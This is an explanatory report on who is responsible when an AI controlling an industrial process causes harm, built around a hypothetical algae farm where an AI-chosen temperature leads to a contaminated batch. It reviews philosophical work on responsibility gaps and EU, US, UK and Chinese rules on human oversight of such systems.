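At the farm, the developer's engineers knew that the AI ignored bacteria, but they assumed that the farm would test its product. The operator expected to answer for the decision but didn't know the AI's limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe almost the same situation in the military, where programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, who overestimate the weapon. Neither case satisfies the condition, because no one person both understands the system's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

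Someone can still be responsible when tracing fails. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is still responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, the owner's responsibility goes back to the day the farm stopped testing every batch. Users also have a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do their job properly, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. The farm's operator could hardly have made this check, because the developer's note never reached the farm.

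The two conditions are useful for finding weaknesses before an accident, but meeting them doesn't guarantee safety. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. If the owner had known about the bacteria and used the AI to maximise growth anyway, the system would have been under meaningful human control and the owner would have been guilty of the harm.

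### Is there really a gap?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects Matthias's conclusion. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument as follows: if responsibility for a machine's action leads back to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If it leads back to nobody and the machine can't be a fitting target of blame, the demand to hold someone responsible is a mistake, so there is still no gap.

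*Find the Gap* argues against Matthias that people often lack full knowledge and control of what they do, yet still manage to hold each other responsible.

The contaminated batch fits this view well, because its causes include ordinary decisions about testing, staffing and limits, all of which people could have made differently.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that harm from AI usually leaves too many responsible people rather than too few. Kiener is concerned with answerability, the obligation to explain to the people harmed what one did and why. Someone is answerable if they caused or contributed to the harm and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. Blame also requires some fault.

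In one of Kiener's examples, a self-driving car speeds up because its software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for clear weather. The car skids because its owner has fitted tyres with less grip. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but the software's engineer and the car's owner are both answerable for it. One contributor's responsibility doesn't reduce another's, so the farm's owner can't escape responsibility by pointing out that the integrator also made a mistake.

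When many people are responsible, each can blame the others. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists typical excuses, which would be easy to make after the contaminated batch: the developer only supplied a model, the integrator followed the reactor's manual, the owner relied on experts, and the operator trusted the system. Each excuse is partly true. The paper also distinguishes having no one to blame afterwards from having no one aware, able and motivated enough to prevent the harm. The farm clearly had the second problem, even if someone could be blamed afterwards.

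### Harm that nobody could foresee

The contaminated batch is an easy case for Tigard and Kiener because all four parties could have done better. Suppose instead that the developer trained the AI to avoid conditions that favour known bacteria, the integrator set sensible limits, the owner tested every batch, and the operator understood the system. The AI then chooses an unusual combination of temperature, light and pH that makes the algae themselves produce a toxin. No scientist has described this toxin and no test can detect it, so the batch is sold and 40 customers fall ill, as before.

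Matthias would say that nobody is responsible and that society should share the cost, as it does with other accidents that are nobody's fault. Tigard's argument leads to the same practical result without calling it a gap. But avoiding the term settles only what to call the situation, and the customers may still feel that someone owes them something. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) defines a gap as this kind of mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories can assign and the amount that people strongly intuit someone should bear.

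Kiener's answer is more useful to the customers. It builds on the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of their own, runs over a child. Nobody should blame the driver, but a driver who shrugged it off as bad luck would wrong the family again. The driver owes them an explanation and an acknowledgement of what happened. Goetze (2022) similarly argues in *Mind the Gap* that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design, even when they aren't to blame for the harm those systems cause.

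At the farm, the owner and the developer would have to explain what the AI did, show what precautions they took, and help find the toxin. This requirement is worthwhile but modest, because a company could meet much of it with a sincere letter. Whether the company must also pay compensation is a legal question.

A farm without AI could also produce an unknown toxin by bad luck, and few people would call that a responsibility gap. But AI may make this more likely. If the AI can combine ten temperatures, ten light levels and ten pH values, it has 1,000 settings to choose from, while a grower might have used only 20 of them over the years. Although nobody could have predicted this toxin, the owner could have predicted that the AI would try conditions in which nobody had tested the product. Letting it do so means accepting an unknown risk on the customers' behalf, and someone should answer for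 that decision.

Matthias is right that truly unforeseeable harm can therefore leave nobody to blame. But an owner shouldn't be able to claim that a harm was unforeseeable merely because nobody looked for it. We can tell the difference by checking what each party investigated before the AI went live.

### Records that explain a decision

After an accident, investigators need to find out why the AI made its proposal and why nobody stopped it. The farm's record of who clicked "approve" answers neither question. A better one would include:

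- the version of the AI, the sensor readings it used and its forecast
- the limits in force, with the name of the person who set them and the reason
- exactly what the operator saw, and how many other proposals were waiting
- changes to testing and staffing, since these mattered as much as the click

With these records, an engineer could rerun the AI on that night's readings with a limit of 26 °C and see what it would have proposed. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes a system for this kind of work, which traces the causes of a particular event instead of assessing the AI in general. Because the records contain only what was measured, the farm should also keep a small sample of every batch so that a laboratory can test it later for bacteria or toxins.

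### A named person with real authority

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that governance frameworks hold a named person, not the AI, accountable for the AI's risks. At the farm, that person might be the production manager, who would approve the AI's temperature range and any cut in testing. The manager would need to receive the developer's note before the AI went live. The same person would then both understand the AI's limits and know that others will hold them responsible, as tracing requires.

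A manager who is named as answerable for harm but can't spend money on tests or add a second operator will take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, just as an operator would. The owner should therefore either give the manager authority over the AI's limits, the testing and the night staffing, or keep those decisions and answer for them personally.

Holding the company responsible also has limits. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that liability gives firms a reason to take care but doesn't explain what would stop an AI from taking a harmful shortcut. The owner might pay for a temperature limit to avoid a lawsuit, but only the limit would have kept the culture at 26 °C.

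### The power to stop without a penalty

The EDPS warns that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. The farm's rule about written explanations also discourages overrides, because approving a proposal takes one click and rejecting it takes half an hour of paperwork.

Suppose holding a batch for a laboratory test costs the farm €600, and recalling a contaminated batch costs €300,000. Holding the batch is worthwhile if the chance of contamination is above 1 in 500. But if the operator loses a €50 bonus for every delayed batch and gains nothing by preventing a recall, the operator has a reason to release a batch that should be held. The owner should pay the bonus even when a batch is delayed, and let operators stop a batch without proving that something is wrong. A manager can review the decision in the morning.

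Operators also need protection from punishment for honest mistakes, or they will hide them. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, recommend the "just culture" that EU aviation rules describe. Under it, front-line workers aren't punished for decisions that fit their experience and training, but they can be punished for gross negligence or wilful violations. The farm's operator would be protected if they approved a proposal that looked like 1,500 harmless ones, but not if they had already smelled that the culture had gone bad.

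### Independent investigation

The owner, the integrator and the developer all have an interest in the outcome of an investigation, so none of them should run it. The same concern arose with the two reviews of the Iberian blackout. A small farm can't afford its own independent investigators, but a food safety authority or an insurer could supply them. The investigators would need access to the AI and its training records, so the owner should secure that access in the contract before anything goes wrong.

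Johnsen and Park treat "human error" as the start of an investigation instead of its conclusion. The method they describe works outwards from the event, and at the farm it would raise these questions:

1. What happened, and what did the operator understand at the time?
2. What influenced the decision, such as the approval screen and the number of proposals?
3. Which safeguards should have stopped the batch, and why didn't they?
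4. How did the owner decide on staffing and testing?
5. Did inspectors or regulations miss the problem?

If an investigation stopped at the first question, the owner might retrain or dismiss the operator. The next operator would see the same screen, and the AI could still choose 32 °C. If the integrator had copied the 15 to 35 °C range to 30 other farms, they would all have the same problem, so the investigators should publish what they find.

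## What does the law require of those who run and oversee such a plant?

The European Union has passed a law that requires human oversight of AI it classes as high-risk, but the requirement doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Many AI systems that choose setpoints in chemical plants and on farms probably won't be covered. Older safety law already covers dangerous plants, whatever controls them, and mostly leaves it to the owner to show that the plant is safe.

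### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system. At a plant, the deployer is usually the owner, which is also the provider if it builds its own AI.

Article 14 is about design. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively while it runs. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to:

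- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it does
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The stop button is easy to provide at the heated tank because the PID loop can keep holding a fixed setpoint. On a fish farm, the stop button would need a backup controller to keep the oxygen flowing.

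The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the plant's owner, as the deployer, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell workers before using it in their workplace. If the owner has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

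Article 26 sets no minimum number of operators and leaves owners free to organise their own staff. An owner could cut a crew from four to two without breaking an explicit rule, although a regulator might argue that the remaining two lacked the necessary support. Proof of compliance can also be thin. Firms tend to point to an organisation chart and assume it is enough, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

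Six months of logs may not be enough to trace slow damage. If an AI's setpoints corrode a vessel over three years, the records of its first decisions could be gone by the time the vessel leaks. The law also requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose, so an owner would be wise to keep the logs much longer.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The first of these duties should have started in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The dates that matter to a plant are now:

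| Law | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Revised Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as water supply | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act duties for products under Annex I, Section A, such as pressure equipment | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

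An AI already in use on the relevant date is exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, so a vendor that sells its first unit in November 2027 could keep selling identical ones for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which matters to towns that run their own waterworks. It is less clear whether daily retraining, which Google's BCOOLER did, counts as a design change.

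Providers also have little official guidance on what counts as good enough. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned harmonised standards for high-risk AI had appeared, and it concerns quality management. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has written a guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*, but only following a harmonised standard gives a provider a legal presumption of compliance.

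### A waterworks

An AI system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, or because it belongs to a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I. For a plant, both routes depend on the term "safety component". Since the Omnibus, the term has meant a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them.

Annex III covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. A waterworks is therefore in a listed sector, but each of its AI systems needs a separate answer. Consider three of them:

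- **An AI that monitors water pressure** is probably high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, includes an AI pressure sensor for water supply.
- **An AI that schedules the pumps to save electricity** probably isn't, unless its failure could endanger people.
- **An AI that sets the chlorine dose** is hard to classify. Too little chlorine could make a whole town ill. But *Recital 55*, in the Act's preamble, describes these safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people, and adds that the infrastructure can function without them. A waterworks that relies on chlorine can't function without dosing.

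Read strictly, the law would require a competent overseer for the AI that only measures the pressure, but not for the AI that doses the water. The Commission doesn't apply this reading consistently in its examples. It classifies an AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, although that AI controls the traffic much as the dosing AI controls the water. It also classifies systems that detect anomalies in electricity grids as high-risk or not depending on how the operator uses the result.

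*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the category a "narrow gateway". For instance, the draft excludes an AI that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline, partly because the existing safety systems work independently of it. A provider could make the same argument for the chlorine AI if a separate analyser shut off the supply whenever the dose was wrong. The exclusion usefully gives owners a reason to install independent protection, but doing so would also remove the legal duty to appoint a competent overseer.

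A provider that thinks its system qualifies for an exemption first assesses this itself, records its reasons and registers the system, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). The authorities can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. All these guidelines are still non-binding drafts. The target for the final version is the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

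### A chemical plant

Annex III doesn't list chemical plants, so their AI can be high-risk only through the product laws in Annex I, such as those on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres. The AI must be a safety component of such a product, or be the product itself, and the law must require an outside body to assess the product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the clear example of an AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown. They add that a manufacturer can't avoid the classification by opting to assess its own product against official standards.

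An AI that chooses setpoints to save steam has no safety purpose, so whether it counts as a safety component depends on what happens when it fails. The draft compares two AI systems for home heating. One optimises combustion in a gas appliance, and it counts as a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion. The other arranges the heating around the household's habits and doesn't count, because its failure would only make the home uncomfortable or the bill higher.

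By the same logic, the heated tank's AI would count if a bad decision could burst the steam jacket. It probably wouldn't count if fixed limits and an independent trip ensured that a bad decision could only waste steam or spoil the product. A controller like the one at ENEOS might or might not count if a European plant installed it.

The draft says that an add-on or a remote service can be a "component", but it doesn't explain when software that optimises a whole plant becomes a component of one vessel. Owners and vendors may disagree about this for some time.

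### An algae farm

Food production isn't on the list of critical infrastructure in Annex III of the AI Act, which RTR, the Austrian communications regulator, reproduces in its guidance. A separate EU law on the resilience of critical entities does cover large-scale food production, but the AI Act uses only that law's list of digital infrastructure.

A farm could still have a high-risk system in its machines. Suppose a robot moves the harvest trays, and a camera system that keeps learning stops the robot when a person comes too close. The camera system is high-risk because it is a safety component, and the Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment of safety components that evolve through machine learning.

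But the Omnibus moved machinery into a different section of Annex I, so Articles 14 and 26 won't apply to the robot directly. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that give a consistent level of protection. Those requirements must reflect the parts of the AI Act listed in the Omnibus, which include Article 14 but not Article 26. The manufacturer will have to design the robot for human oversight, but the farm will have no duty under the AI Act to appoint a competent overseer. General workplace law still requires the farm to train people who use the robot.

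EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers wanted this change because it spares them a separate assessment under the AI Act. *AI omnibus* (2026), by the technology industry lobby group DIGITALEUROPE, estimates that a typical small or medium-sized company would save up to €600,000 in the first year.

The AI that proposed 32 °C for the contaminated batch probably isn't high-risk, even though its failure made 40 people ill, because it isn't a safety component of a machine or pressure vessel that needs outside assessment. It might be high-risk if it also ran a pressurised steam steriliser. Similarly, under the draft guidelines, a farm AI that aims chemical sprays can fall within the rules because it could spray people, while one that optimises irrigation normally doesn't.

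The high-risk rules would have addressed some of what went wrong at the farm. They require the provider to tell the deployer about a system's known limitations, so the developer's note about clean cultures would have had to reach the owner. The only staff duty that does apply is Article 4, which requires every company using AI to support its employees' understanding of it. The Omnibus weakened this article, which now states that companies don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

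EU food hygiene law gives the customers more protection. It requires a food business to identify the steps where a hazard could get in, set a limit for each critical step, monitor it, and correct the process when the limit is broken. Whether or not it used an AI, a farm that did this properly would have limited the temperature or tested every batch.

### Machinery and product liability

The Machinery Regulation puts most of its duties on manufacturers. A machine whose behaviour evolves through learning must not act beyond the task and space defined for it, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The machine must also record data about its safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year.

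An owner who changes a machine can become its manufacturer under this law. For example, the farm might connect an AI to its harvesting centrifuge and let it choose higher speeds than the maker planned for. If this change creates a danger that requires new guards or other protection, the farm has to meet the manufacturer's duties for the modified centrifuge.

The revised Product Liability Directive determines who compensates people after an accident. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

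The 40 customers' simplest claim is against the farm, because a food powder full of harmful bacteria is defective no matter who chose the temperature. They could also sue the AI's developer, but would have to show that the AI was defective. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The operator's approval of the change doesn't reduce what the developer owes the customers.

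The directive has two important gaps:

- A manufacturer can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may remove this defence. It would probably protect the farm if its algae produced a toxin unknown to science.
- Companies can't claim for their own losses. If an AI wrecks a reactor, the owner has to rely on its contract with the vendor.

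### Major-hazard law

Chemical plants with large amounts of dangerous substances must follow older rules that apply whether or not an AI is involved. In the EU, the Seveso III Directive requires the owner to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and to be able to prove this to the authorities at any time. The owner must have procedures for safe operation, alarms and changes to the plant. The most dangerous sites must also submit a safety report and review it at least every five years.

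In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates these plants through its process safety management standard. It applies above set quantities, such as 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of a flammable liquid. Several of its requirements affect an AI-managed plant:

- **Procedures:** The owner must write down how to run the plant in each phase, including start-up and emergencies. The procedures have to give the operating limits, what happens outside them and how to get back. The owner certifies every year that they are up to date.
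- **Shutdown:** The procedures must make qualified operators responsible for emergency shutdown and describe when it is necessary.
- **Training:** Operators need refresher training at least every three years, and the owner must check that they understood it.
- **Hazard analysis:** A team must examine what could go wrong, including human error and the failure of controls, and update this analysis every five years.
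- **Changes:** Before changing the technology, equipment or procedures, the owner must assess the effect on safety and train the people concerned.

These rules come closer than Article 26 to testing whether people can run the plant. An owner can't easily write a procedure for returning to the safe range if nobody knows how to do it without the AI. But refresher training every three years is very infrequent for a skill operators no longer use in their daily work.

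The rule on changes is poorly suited to an AI that keeps learning. An AI that retrained daily would need a safety review every day if each retraining counted as a change, but if retraining never counted, the AI could come to run the plant very differently without anyone reviewing it. A sensible owner would review the AI's fixed limits and its retraining procedure once, and again whenever either changed.

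OSHA's standard mostly concerns chemicals that could poison, burn or explode, so it wouldn't cover an ordinary algae farm. A similar US Environmental Protection Agency programme may cover a waterworks that stores more than 2,500 pounds of chlorine.

### Official guidance on AI in control systems

The most specific official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published with Australia's cyber agency and partners in other countries in December 2025. It isn't binding, but it advises owners of operational technology (the computers and networks that control physical equipment) to understand AI's risks, use it only where it suits the task, test and govern it, keep people in a position to oversee it, and make sure it can fail safely.

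CISA and its partners advise against letting language models make safety decisions in a plant, and warn that operators can lose the skills to manage without AI. They also recommend sending data out of the control network for an AI to analyse, instead of giving the AI permanent access to the network. An adviser like Evonik's could work this way, but Honeywell's agent at Borouge needs access to the control network because it sends its decisions straight to the plant.

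Britain's Health and Safety Executive applies existing health and safety law to AI. Companies must assess the risks that AI creates at work and reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. No rule requires every system to have a person in the loop.

China also relies on its general safety law, the Work Safety Law. As amended in 2021, it requires a company that adopts new technology to understand its safety characteristics, take protective measures and give staff special training. It also forbids companies to switch off safety alarms and protective equipment or falsify data from them. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services for the public, so they do not apply to a language model that a company uses only inside its plant.

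The Chinese government wants industry to adopt AI quickly, as the State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 called for. Methods for testing the resulting systems seem to be at an early stage. *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet CGTN, reports on a forum about the reliability of industrial AI agents at a Beijing conference in December 2026, but it mentions no new rules.

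### Does a competent overseer make oversight effective?

A waterworks could appoint a qualified operator, explain automation bias in a training course, install a stop button and still have nobody who would catch the AI's mistakes. The operator may go a year without seeing a mistake, and even training that includes automation failures may not stop people from following wrong advice.

On the evidence, a regulator can learn very little about whether human oversight works from the fact that a plant has appointed an overseer. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a broader criticism, that the Act relies on human oversight without any evidence that it works. This goes too far for industrial plants. For example, people stepped in when an algorithm stopped watering its tomatoes in the Wageningen greenhouse.

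There is a reasonable case for requiring a person anyway. People notice things the designers left out, such as a bad smell from an algae culture. An inspector can easily check who is on shift and what training they have had. A legal duty also gives operators an argument when they ask for more time or training. Without that duty, the owner's cheapest choice may be to have nobody there.

The law could instead make the owner prove that the whole arrangement is safe, and let the owner decide how much of the work people do. The legal scholar Ben Green argued for something similar in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight expected of them, and that the policies can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Green would require government agencies to produce evidence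 that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm. Green wrote about public administration, but the argument applies fairly well to plants.

Proof is hard to get, however. The owner would need about 30 years of operation without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that an AI fails dangerously less than 0.1 times a year, the usual assumption for an ordinary control loop. The ENEOS tower's four years without problems from the model are compatible with a rate of up to 0.75 a year. Engineers would need about 300 successful tests to show that a trip works at least 99% of the time, which is far more practical. A requirement for proven safety would therefore push owners towards simple, independent safeguards, and they would rarely have to prove much about the AI itself.

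Regulators mostly ask for both safe design and human oversight. The AI Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* reproduces, combines human oversight with built-in limits that the AI can't override. Seveso III requires proof of safety as well as written procedures for the people who run the plant.

A regulator could also demand proof that the oversight works. If an operator caught all 29 errors planted in a simulator, the owner could be 95% confident that the operator catches at least 90% of errors like those. None of the laws described here explicitly requires such a test. But Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively", and a provider could use such a test to show that they can.
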